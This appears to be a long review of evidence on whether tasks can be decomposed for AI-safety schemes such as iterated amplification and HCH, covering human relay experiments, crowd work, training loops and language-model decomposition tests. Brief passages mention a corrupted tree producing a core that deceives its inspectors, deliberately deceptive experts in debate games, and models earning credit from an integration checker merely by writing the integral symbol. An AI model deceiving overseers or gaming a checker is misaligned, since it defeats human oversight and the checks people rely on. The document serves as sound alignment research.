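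*Universality and security amplification* asks whether, under low-bandwidth oversight, an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions is still universal. If so, those answers form a small core for reasoning, and a large enough group could reason just by looking them up repeatedly. Christiano points out that some core must exist if people are universal at all, since it could include every question a person can put into words in a lifetime, but we don't know whether a small one exists. Assuming that amplification works well, he thought it equally likely to use an explicit core that people understand or a messy one learned from them.

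One proposal was to use high-bandwidth workers only to design the low-bandwidth core, which larger trees could then use safely. A tree of 10^15 people who read freely might be small enough to avoid a successful attack, even if a tree of 10^20 would not be. But a corrupted tree could produce a corrupted core, perhaps one that also deceives the people who inspect it.

Thought experiments can prove that a requirement exists. The 901-bit strings show that some conceivable know-how can't survive division into short sessions, but not how much of a doctor's or an engineer's know-how is like that. Yudkowsky's one-day mathematicians show that a tree needs some way to connect small steps to their purpose, but not how often real trees would lack one. Christiano's optimism came largely from a game in which people suggested tasks that seemed hard to divide and he looked for a decomposition. He found it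 very hard to get stuck, but he could see the whole task, which no worker in the tree can.

Trials with people can partly test whether expertise and insight can be split into short tasks, though they are more informative when they succeed. Another participant in these debates didn't expect a small group to solve hard textbook exercises without extra help, such as automated ways to divide the work, but thought iterated amplification could still succeed. If ten people fail at an exercise, they may have lacked a skill that no tree of short tasks can supply, or they may have needed far more people.

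## Evidence from people: relay experiments, crowd work and organisations

By July 2018, Ought had tested decomposition only informally, with one user at a time splitting a question into subquestions and answering them all. Someone working this way still remembers the whole problem, so these tests can't show how much is lost when each worker sees only a fragment. Over the next 18 months, Ought had groups of people work under conditions closer to those in HCH, first on programming puzzles and then on questions about short texts.

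### Ten minutes each

In autumn 2018, about 100 programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler in an experiment called Relay. Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. One puzzle is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left notes in a shared document and code in an editor for the next player, who had seen none of the work until then. The relay ended when someone found the right answer, which the website can check.

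A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Ought counted 281 turns on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work in total, and the players solved four of the puzzles.

Most relays were short. The average puzzle got seven turns, or 70 minutes, which is within the range one person would need alone. If a relay takes three times as long, a puzzle needs between one and four and a half hours, and most of these relays would have stopped too early. Four solutions out of 40 could therefore reflect either a modest slowdown or a hopeless one.

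Before anyone played, Rohin Shah predicted a slowdown of more than 50 times on one puzzle about cubes. He estimated that the puzzle would take over 250 hours, or 1,500 players, more than five times the work in the whole experiment. He reasoned that explaining a problem is hard even between two copies of the same person when only one of them knows the answer. He said he had not properly accounted for clever strategies that players might develop over time. He was more hopeful about 45-minute puzzles, although he thought the fifth player might ignore the notes and work out the answer.

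Wentworth later heard from a participant that something like this had happened. Players spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work, until one person ignored the document and solved the puzzle alone. Other accounts are more mixed. On one puzzle, players built on each other's work and reached the answer in three turns. Another participant remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending all ten minutes reading. This player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

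The 41 players in the longest relay made substantial progress, but one faulty line of code was still there at the end. Nobody had enough time to understand the program and find the mistake.

Ought noted that some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, so a failed relay might reflect their skill rather than the division of work. It also noted that new players tended to try to make as much progress as possible in their own turn, when simplifying the notes and planning the next turn would have helped the group more. The organisers eventually concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than people working alone, and they had not compared the two rigorously. Shah thought the players could have done significantly better with a protocol designed in advance.

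### Trees of reading questions

Ought's web app Mosaic came closer to HCH. Participants built a tree of questions and subquestions, and each saw one workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test.

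Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long. The increase in working hours was even larger if several people worked on the same question. The sessions lasted only an hour, so the groups finished just a few of the questions they attempted.

Some of the difficulty came from the set-up. Ought had planned for a human manager to assign the workspaces, but this proved harder than expected, so its developers wrote an automatic scheduler. The 90-second limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much text each worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited time. They answered the subquestions that people could clearly have divided further, so that the experiment could test the ones where this was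 in doubt.

Ought was reluctant to draw conclusions about decomposition itself. It found the work neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and was confident that the participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. But it thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, confirmed that these small-scale trials used people who already knew the research background.

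### Checking an expert's answer

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking participants to produce answers to asking them to judge experts' answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that producing an answer to any interesting question required an extremely large tree. Checking an answer is often easier, as with a completed Sudoku, and there is little point in using a tree to reproduce what an expert can already do.

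In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review each gave an answer, one honest and one intended to deceive. The judge could ask up to six questions, and the experts could lie about anything except quotations and their position in the text. Each question started another contest, in which a new judge chose between the experts' two answers to it.

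By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments. The trees still grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without settling the original question. To keep trees manageable, Ought had the experts agree to follow a single path and accept each other's answers elsewhere, as in debate.

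Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing repeatedly, but many of their strategies worked only under the game's particular rules or for music reviews. Ought decided that a few people with a background in probability and logic should design the strategies instead. It had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, even on short reviews.

### One step of an argument at a time

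Ought's next experiment removed the back-and-forth questioning. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert added quotations that undermined each step. In the simplest arguments, quotations supported the claim directly. The larger ones averaged 4.2 steps, with quotations supporting subclaims that supported the claim.

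Each judge estimated how likely one step was to hold, and an argument passed only if every step did. At least four people judged each step, for a total of 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, guessing correctly in 20 of 51 cases. The table gives the results after Ought chose, for each type of argument, the most favourable pass marks that kept false acceptances rare.

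| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Seeing the evidence helped, but 69% is a modest result when rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The score also depends heavily on the pass mark. The last row uses roughly the lowest probability that any judge gave a step, and requires it to be above 23%. Using the median probability and requiring 75% would have reduced the score to 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

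The comparison between the last two rows matters most for decomposability, because it tests whether an extra layer lets people judge arguments they couldn't judge before. With the extra layer, judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim, a difference too small to mean much. Some judges of the larger arguments also saw more text. Ought acknowledged both points, and added that its own employees had written the claims and arguments and had chosen claims that suited two layers.

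The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", but meant immature adults. The clues to this meaning were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, while the opposing expert could answer only with a quotation of up to 200 characters. A written explanation would probably have been enough to refute the claim, so this failure came largely from the experiment's rules.

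Missing evidence was harder to spot. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the gap, and a quotation couldn't show them that evidence was missing. At one pass mark, Ought counted nine false claims that got through, and judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

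Some true claims failed because the support for them was spread across a passage. For example, a critic may praise a film by describing its scenes, so that the paragraph is clearly favourable although no single sentence is. This is a small example of knowledge that is difficult to pass on in pieces. Ought expected larger trees to help, and hoped that a tree five layers deep would reliably handle more claims than one with two, but it ended these experiments at the end of 2019 before getting that far. It went on to build Elicit, a tool that first helped people make forecasts. A reader later commented on the announcement of the results by Owain Evans, one of the researchers, asking what had happened and what it implied for alignment methods that rely on decomposition.

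### Paid crowds and fixed workflows

Researchers studying paid online crowds had divided larger jobs among workers before Ought did. In CrowdForge, which Kittur, Smus and colleagues presented in 2011, some workers split a job into parts, others do the parts and others combine the results. To write an encyclopaedia article, one worker proposes an outline, others each find facts for one heading, and others turn the facts into paragraphs. On average, readers rated these articles higher than articles written by a single worker. The division works well because a paragraph about a city's museums hardly depends on the one about its transport. The researchers had also worked out in advance how to divide the job.

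Amplification requires the workers themselves to figure out how to divide a task. Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann tested this in 2012 with Turkomatic, a system in which crowd workers decide whether to split a task and write the subtasks for others. Crowds that planned without supervision were only partly successful. Quality improved substantially when the person who requested the work watched the plan develop and corrected it. Such supervision is possible for a job with a few dozen parts but not for a tree of 10^30 workers.

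More tightly connected work caused further difficulties. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine, 2017) studied six crowd teams with 22 workers in total. Each team had to develop a website by following a workflow, a plan that divides the project into tasks in advance. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often prevented them from changing the plan when they learned something new. Drawing on earlier research about organisations, the paper argues that all sufficiently complex work requires open-ended adaptation, so fixed workflows may be fundamentally limited.

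HCH is more flexible than that, because each worker reads one answer before writing the next subquestion. But if a worker far down the tree discovers that the whole plan is wrong, they can only tell the worker above, who may not know enough about the plan to see why it matters.

### What companies suggest

Companies and professions provide evidence on a much larger scale. According to Stanford GSB, the researchers Miton and Jackson argue that many technologies would never have developed without ways of distributing thinking among people. One way is to limit what each person has to know. For example, simple controls let almost anyone drive a car. Miton calls this a trade-off, because such controls also widen the gap between using a technology and understanding it. That gap matters little to a driver, but it is a problem for an overseer who has to notice a backdoor hidden in a computer design.

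Wentworth's 2022 criticism of decomposition relied on evidence of this kind. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about work that involves the outside world. But he thought people find it hard to discover new ways of dividing a problem. Anyone who could do this reliably could make a great deal of money. IDA also needs good divisions at every level, so a single subproblem that nobody can divide may ruin the final answer.

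One of his examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business wants and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to produce a much better contract than the two could together. He had seen the same thing at technology companies, where a product designer who could also program did far better than a designer and an engineer who had to explain things to each other. These are one person's observations, without measurements, but many readers will recognise them. People have also had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries.

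Another participant in the discussion, an engineer, gave a more specific explanation. Engineers divide a project with abstractions, simplified descriptions that let people use a component without knowing how it works inside. An abstraction leaks when the hidden details matter. The engineer thought ten people could design a better device than any one of them, but only because they constantly explained things to each other until their understanding overlapped. On one project, the engineer had sketched algorithms, read specifications for lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the users needed. Changing an algorithm might be the easiest way to solve a problem with a laser, but someone who knew only about lasers would not think of it. The engineer expected a team of 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, to fail completely.

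This resembles the proof about matrices and cubic equations, where the main idea was to connect two facts that no worker had a reason to consider together. More workers can search through more pairs of components, but someone still has to recognise the useful pair.

One commenter objected that groups obviously accomplish things that individuals can't, and that a start-up's value rises roughly in line with its number of employees. Wentworth replied that successful companies hire more people because they are already successful. Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. A group of 100 people also works 100 times as many hours as one person. Decomposability depends on whether a group can succeed without *any* member doing a large share of the thinking, and company growth is little evidence either way.

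### How HCH differs from a company

HCH would not be an ordinary company, and its defenders think the differences matter more than the similarities.

| Difference | Why it might help HCH | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| All copies have the same goals | They have less reason to mislead each other or compete for credit | Well-meaning people still fail to pass on what others need to know |
| Every copy can use the same protocol | Designing it takes the same effort for ten copies as for 10^30 | Wentworth accepted this, but wanted more tests with people |
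| The tree can have 2^100 workers | They can use strategies that no company could try | Organisations seem to work worse as they grow |
| The work need not be efficient | Most workers can look for mistakes | Extra workers can't help someone who doesn't know whom to believe |

Wei Dai based his point about conflicts of interest on the theory of the firm, the part of economics that explains why companies exist and how they are organised. In its standard models, a monopoly does harm because its owner profits from charging too much. If everyone in these models had the same goals, it would be hard to explain why large companies with layers of managers exist.

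Wentworth had studied the same theory and drawn a different lesson. He thought a major limit on organisations was credit assignment, working out whose contribution made a result better or worse. He thought the missing information mattered at least as much as the incentive problem that economists usually focus on. For example, people can learn from prices how valuable a resource is to others, which is useful even in a group with a single goal. He acknowledged that economic theory has a gap here, because it usually explains the need for prices by assuming that people's goals conflict.

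Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, but spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough. They then agreed that each person could do as they liked, as long as they calculated the risk and paid the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The example supports Wentworth's claim that cooperation takes effort even among people who trust each other. But it also supports Shah's point about protocols, since one well-chosen rule removed most of that effort.

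Wei Dai responded that people in real organisations have an incentive to exaggerate their contributions, so their experience can't show how hard credit assignment would be without that incentive. He asked for a theory or model that predicted the problem for HCH. Wentworth pointed to coordination problems in the small companies he had worked for, where he had seen little of this behaviour. This evidence is relevant, but it doesn't separate the effect of shared goals from the effect of differences in skill and background, which copies of one person would not have.

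Shah conceded that having 2^100 workers is a reason for optimism only if a small group of people with 15 minutes each does at least slightly better than one such person, and a medium-sized group does better than a small one. He thought that small teams in the real world do beat individuals. This is the local help assumption, and performance can still level off even if it holds in every round.

A programmer in the same discussion guessed, from a handful of projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. A company with 100 employees would then do only ten times as much as one person, which is poor value for the salaries. HCH has no salaries to pay, and its output would keep growing with size, so 10^30 workers would do 10^15 times as much as one. The guess is based on teams of up to about 100 people, so it is little use as a forecast, but it shows how diminishing returns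 that would make a company unprofitable could be acceptable for HCH.

In an earlier discussion, another defender argued that the failures of bureaucracies suggest HCH would be inefficient, but not incapable. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell who would be a good judge of experts either, so delegating that choice only moves the problem. Even the first question may go wrong, since managers often explain a whole project carefully and still find that their staff have solved a different problem.

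The defender suggested that the person at the top could send the whole question to many teams. Some teams would try different approaches, others would criticise the results, and any of them could ask what the question meant. The defender was fairly confident that a carefully chosen team of experts in the role of H would work out what precautions the tree needed. Wentworth replied that if the team couldn't work this out beforehand, access to the tree wouldn't help, because watching it wouldn't reveal what everyone had overlooked. He added that the same is true of a person's own thinking.

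### What small groups can show about very large trees

No experiment with people can approach 10^30 workers, but some large trees need only a little human input. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used software that stores people's answers and reuses them. He answered questions about how to evaluate two short expressions in a minimal programming language. The software could then evaluate every other expression in that language without him, including some whose evaluation never ends, because the same few steps recur. Reading a film review requires new judgements at almost every step, so a small set of stored answers would cover little of the work.

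How the slowdown in human trials changes with task length matters more than its size. In the Mosaic sessions, the slowdown was twelvefold on a seven-minute question. A task 1,000 times longer would take one person about 117 hours. If the slowdown stays the same, a tree needs about 1,400 hours. If it grows in proportion to the task, the tree needs 1.4 million hours, or 56 million sessions of 90 seconds. HCH could easily provide these, so the limit claim could still be true. But such growth would count against universality, which requires the extra work to stay within a constant multiple.

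To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to keep the sessions the same length and give similar groups longer and longer tasks. Ought's trials varied the type of task, the rules and the participants instead, which suited its aim of learning how to run such experiments. One observer noted that Ought chose tasks where success would support a case for safety, rather than tasks where failure would rule out decomposition.

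The failures are still some evidence that people don't naturally find good decompositions. If they did, we should expect better results on one-page reviews after months of practice. In both Turkomatic and Ought's experiments, progress seemed to require someone who could see the whole task and design or correct the plan. HCH would need to design and correct its plans from inside the tree, at least for problems that nobody has already solved.

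Groups of people also differ from copies of one person, which can make a trial look better or worse than it would with copies. Ought's judges disagreed so much that small changes in the pass mark altered the result. Copies of one judge would probably agree much more often. But if that judge tended to overlook missing evidence, almost every copy would overlook it too, and together they would accept the false claim about the Chinese ban more confidently than Ought's participants did.

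## Training models on answers built from subanswers

In Ought's trials, people answered questions with help from other people, and nobody trained a model on the results. IDA also needs the training step to work, which Christiano and colleagues tested in 2018 on puzzles they already knew how to divide.

### Five puzzles and a program that divides them

In each puzzle, the model X received a set of facts and had to answer questions about them. In one, it had to find the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. In another, it had to work out the value of one variable from definitions such as "x is f(y, z)". The other three tasks were to add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, to find the label belonging to a group of connected points, and to apply a permutation many times.

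A permutation σ rearranges a set of items, and σ(x) is the item that x is sent to. After k applications, x ends up at σ^k(x). A hand-written program took the place of the person H and divided these questions using two rules:

σ^2k(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 back to 1. To find σ^6(1), the program queries X for σ^3(1), which is 2, and then for σ^3(2), which is 5. X then learns to answer 5 directly, without being given the intermediate 2. The program can compute second and third powers without X, because it can look up single applications of σ. Once X has learned those, the program can use X to compute powers 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

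Some decompositions did not make the question smaller but let X's answers improve through comparison. To find the first step of a route, for example, the program sent X that same question, sometimes compared X's suggestion with a random neighbouring point, and kept whichever X rated as closer to the destination.

The method solved all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary supervised learning, where the model sees the correct answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. With amplification, the researchers consulted the program 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle (7,000 for the permutations), because the model trained to imitate H replaced it the rest of the time. X still trained on a very large number of answers, but the loop generated them. Generating the answers roughly doubled the computation per question. Each answer took three to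 ten calls to each model, and X then trained on it about ten times, so producing the answers took about as much computation as training on them.

X was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was in turn slightly less accurate than X was on questions one level simpler, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. These losses add up. If X gets third powers right 99% of the time and imitation adds no further errors, accuracy falls to 98% for seventh powers and 85% for 63rd powers. If X starts at 99.9%, accuracy for 63rd powers is still 98%.

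Christiano and colleagues stress that the puzzles don't show whether people can decompose real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier decompositions those tasks involve. The program also never made a mistake in dividing a question or combining the answers. The experiment does show that the loop can be stable and efficient without labelled answers when a good decomposition is available.

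### Summarising a novel from its parts

The main test on a natural task came three years later from OpenAI. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time. The procedure was as follows:

1. A fixed program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens.
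2. The model summarises each passage. It also sees earlier summaries from the same level, as many as fit.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result. An average book has about 20 of these second-level summaries.
4. The model repeats this, usually for two more levels, until one summary covers the book.

People wrote example summaries for individual steps, and the model learned to imitate them. People then chose between pairs of the model's own summaries. A second model learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward for further training. Reading a whole book took a person over 12 hours and summarizing it took more than another hour, which together was over 50 times as long as a single step. Dividing the task therefore made it practical to collect human feedback.

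The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

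Some of the faults came from dividing the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A detail in a detective story may become important only when a later chapter explains it. A growing resentment between two characters may be a main theme of a book but appear in dozens of small remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary. Ought's judges had the same difficulty with praise spread across a film review.

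The training made such mistakes hard to correct. Raters judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, and above the lowest level that text consisted of other summaries. A rater at the second level would therefore have had no reason to object to the marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues thought it would be better to let raters consult the original book, but the models' short context and the extra work for raters made this impractical.

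Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries from any individual step, because they contained the errors of every level. Training on the upper levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on the entire tree, and the last large model trained on the entire tree was noticeably worse than the one before. The researchers couldn't fully explain this. One possible reason is that people agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries they were working from were incoherent. Amplification needs a reliable training signal at these upper levels, where nobody can judge the answer without help.

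This was only part of IDA. A program chose the divisions, people supplied feedback at every level, and Wu and colleagues didn't train a single model to go straight from book to summary, which would have required a much longer context window. Some models can now read an entire novel, so someone could run this last step, although the tree is much less necessary for such models.

### Loops that search, train and repeat

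*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, connects IDA to the more recent practice of inference scaling, which means letting a model do more computation when it answers a question, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning. Ord treats this as a form of amplification. A developer could train a new model to give the reasoning model's final answers without the reasoning, let the new model reason at length, and repeat.

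His precedent is AlphaGo Zero, whose network learned from its own searches. After 40 days, the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search's choices, and progress stopped. The final system had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. By the usual Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind should score about one point in 200,000 games. At the plateau, search (the amplification step, in IDA's terms) was still adding those 2,130 points, but distillation preserved none of them.

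A loop can plateau because the amplified system has reached its limit, which would count against decomposability. It can also plateau because the model can't learn any more of what the amplified system does, as happened here. Ord thinks the same loop could make language models much more capable, but says it is not at all clear that it would work. It might plateau quickly, need a much larger model for each new round, or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming.

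Those are fields where a computer can often check the answer. The rules of Go provided this check for AlphaGo Zero, and most later loops depend on a similar one. *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) used a numerical checker to teach a small language model to solve integrals. The model wrote easier versions of ten hard integrals, then easier versions of those, about 5,000 in all. It then practised on them while the checker tested each solution. Its accuracy on 100 other integrals rose from 1% to 82%. When the same model practised only on the ten originals, its accuracy never got above 3% and soon fell to zero.

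*LADDER* describes this as recursive decomposition, but the easier problems are practice material, and the method doesn't combine their answers. One example starts with the integral of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1). The "easier" versions are, in order, the integrals of x²/(x⁴ + 1), 1/(x² + 1) and 1/x². Since x⁴ + 2x² + 1 is (x² + 1)², the original simplifies to the second version, but the method doesn't require anyone to notice this. The first version is harder than the original, and Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants turned out harder than intended.

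Accuracy rose quickly for about 250 training steps and then levelled off. Adding more variants kept helping, but more slowly beyond about 6,000. The model still struggled with integrals that require combining several techniques, and IDA depends on that kind of combining. A larger model went from 50% to 73% on a university integration contest. It reached 90% after further practice on variants of each question it had missed, though a question counted as solved if the model got it right at any point during this practice. Early in the project, the checker gave models credit for simply writing out the integration symbol, so the researchers added filters.

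Expert iteration on reasoning traces works similarly. *SIRI* (2025) describes a loop in which the current model generates worked solutions, a reward model labels them, and the developers fine-tune the model on the results. The paper notes that earlier methods of this kind dealt with simple reasoning problems, and that one brought modest gains on a standard set of arithmetic word problems.

A checker can also be used to train the model that chooses the subquestions. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a "decomposer" writes subquestions, and another model uses them in several attempts at the original question. The decomposer's reward depends on whether the subquestions help that model reach the correct answer. This is a plausible way to learn decompositions that nobody wrote by hand, but it requires questions whose correct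 answers are already known.

Training can still depend on an outside standard when there is no explicit checker. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) finds that models' planning improves significantly when each new model trains on selected outputs of earlier ones. The selection can come from a program that validates plans or from users who keep the outputs they like. The paper proves that this process is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for selected outputs and 0 for the rest. If users make the selection, developers may not know what they are rewarding, and the reward may conflict with safety training. IDA would replace users' preferences with H's considered judgement of the subanswers, so it depends on that judgement being good.

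Some training loops don't check the new answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses one in which an answer's reward is the probability the current model assigns to it. Training then makes the model's most likely answers even more likely, and nothing in the reward corrects them if they are wrong. Amplification is meant to supply that correction by putting more work into an answer than the model would do alone.

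*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) instead combined several weak models, each trained to concentrate on earlier models' mistakes. The combined models labelled hard questions, and a stronger model learned from those labels. The weak models improved by up to 6% and the stronger one by up to about 3%. The procedure stops adding models when a new one's error rate, weighted towards the hard cases, is no lower than the original untuned model's. But every weak model attempts the whole question, so these gains come from pooling their answers and provide little evidence about subanswers.

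| Loop | What sets the standard | Combines subanswers? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | a program that divides and combines without mistakes | yes | close to supervised learning, up to the largest puzzles |
| Wu and colleagues | people's judgements of each step | yes | no clear gain from training on upper levels |
| AlphaGo Zero | the rules of Go | searches through moves | levelled off after 40 days |
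| Simonds and Yoshiyama | a numerical checker | no | levelled off at 82% after about 250 steps |
| Agrawal and colleagues | correct answers to easy questions only | no | gains of a few per cent |

The largest gains on difficult problems came from loops with a reliable outside check. Of the two loops that combine subanswers, one succeeded on puzzles with a perfect decomposer, and the other partly succeeded on novels, where errors grew towards the top of the tree. None of the loops tested what IDA was designed for, which is repeatedly amplifying human judgement on a task that nobody can check.

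### What one fast model can hold

Distillation can compress some reasoning well. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), a small model learned to add numbers by writing out the steps. The researchers then trained it to give the answers directly, and its accuracy without written steps rose from 0% to 94.7%. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to several multi-step methods for language models. The distilled models did better than the original model answering directly, and needed less compute than the full methods. One method, Branch-Solve-Merge, divides a task, solves the parts and combines the results, so it resembles one level of a tree. But The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails at Chain of Thought* reports that the approach failed for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its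 reasoning step by step.

The amount of reasoning in the training data also affects accuracy. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) trained models on mixtures of full reasoning and bare final answers. As the share of full reasoning rose from 20% to 40% and then 60%, accuracy with reasoning switched on rose from 34.7% to 36.7% and then 37.5%. Training on final answers alone made the model much faster. IDA trains on final answers, so it gains this speed but depends on the model learning to produce the answers without being shown the reasoning.

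A network can answer in one pass when the task has a shortcut. With only a few layers, it can't apply a permutation σ 63 times in sequence. But it could work out where σ² sends every item, use that to find σ⁴, and continue doubling up to σ³². Combining the results of these five doublings with σ itself gives any power below 64. X may have learned a different method, but it must have found some shortcut like this to answer in one pass.

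Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) tried to teach language models to solve a code-breaking puzzle in which ten symbols stand for the ten digits. The solver sees a few equations in these symbols and must work out which digit each symbol stands for, which operation each equation uses, and whether the numbers are written backwards. There are 3,628,800 ways to match the symbols to the digits, and no symbol on its own provides any information about the right match. A program that tries possibilities and backs out of dead ends solved 71% of the puzzles.

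Patel wrote out the program's search as a chain of reasoning and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on it. Across eleven versions of the text and several further training methods, the model solved only 1% to 7% of the problems. Its arithmetic was correct on at least 97% of lines, but its decisions to keep or reject a possibility were right only 16% to 57% of the time. It had learned to reproduce the form of a search, but not to use the results to guide its decisions. In one case it needed a product ending in 4, correctly noted that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and concluded on the same line that nothing matched.

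When Patel revealed the code, so that the model only had to work forwards, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%. Revealing half the code barely helped. On another puzzle, about strings of bits, training on the model's own successful searches raised accuracy from 53% to 68%, while a hand-written explanation that skipped the search lowered it to about 5%. A program solves 99% of these puzzles.

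This is one independent researcher's study, and most of its training adjusted only a small part of the model. It also trained the model to write out the search, whereas IDA would train it to give only the answer. Training on answers alone avoids the problem of imitating each decision, but if an answer can be found only by search, a model that answers in one pass has even less computation to find it with. A tree of workers could easily divide this search, with each worker testing a few possibilities, so decomposition could succeed on this puzzle while distillation fails.

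The team that won the competition Patel took these puzzles from got around this by having its model memorise a list of 4,205 candidate patterns and check the relevant ones, instead of searching from scratch. A tree could in principle produce such a list and pass it on to the next model. But someone first had to realise that the possibilities could be reduced to a list short enough to memorise.

Developers could also skip distillation and run the whole tree for every answer, but the number of calls then grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

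## Tests of task decomposition in language models

Researchers can test amplification without distillation. A language model splits a question, passes the parts to fresh copies of itself and combines their answers, and nobody trains a model on the result. The model stands in for H as well as X, so these tests need almost no human time and can be far larger than Ought's. They mix three abilities, all of which decomposability requires:

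- **Executing** a decomposition that someone else has supplied.
- **Finding** a decomposition, by working out how to divide the task.
- **Recombining** the partial answers into an answer to the whole question.

A good score on one test is weak evidence about the others, since a clerk who can follow any procedure perfectly may still be unable to write one.

### Early tests with GPT-3

The research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, each preceded by ten examples. The examples showed only the final answers in one version and each step of the simplification in the other, where GPT-3 also worked step by step. A problem's depth is the minimum number of operations that have to happen in sequence.

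| Depth | Correct when answering at once | Correct when writing out the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

Writing out steps also gives a model more computation, because it processes every extra token. To control for this, EleutherAI padded the short version with spaces until it was as long as the version with steps. Accuracy at depth 1 fell slightly, from 15.4% to 13.9%, so the improvement came from the intermediate results, not the extra processing.

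A harder test used problems that defined functions in terms of one another. One call to GPT-3 listed the values it needed to find first, and a separate call combined them. GPT-3 got 22% right at one level, against 2.8% when it answered directly, but only 0.9% at three levels. However, the example prompts EleutherAI published for this test contain mistakes. One gives f(5) as 5 but then uses the correct value, 44, in the calculation. If the experiment used these prompts, they may have taught GPT-3 to ignore the subanswers.

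On multiple-choice word problems with five options, where guessing would give 20%, GPT-3 never scored above 22.5%. EleutherAI suspected that the hard part was working out the right calculation from the words, a step the worked examples didn't spell out.

Other early studies found related weaknesses. Press and colleagues (2022) described a "compositionality gap", in which a model may correctly identify an opera's composer and, when asked separately, that composer's birthplace, but fail when asked where the opera's composer was born. Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that accuracy on problems such as multiplication fell sharply as the number of steps grew. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) found that when models answered subquestions separately, their stated reasoning more faithfully reflected how they reached their answers, but the answers were somewhat less accurate.

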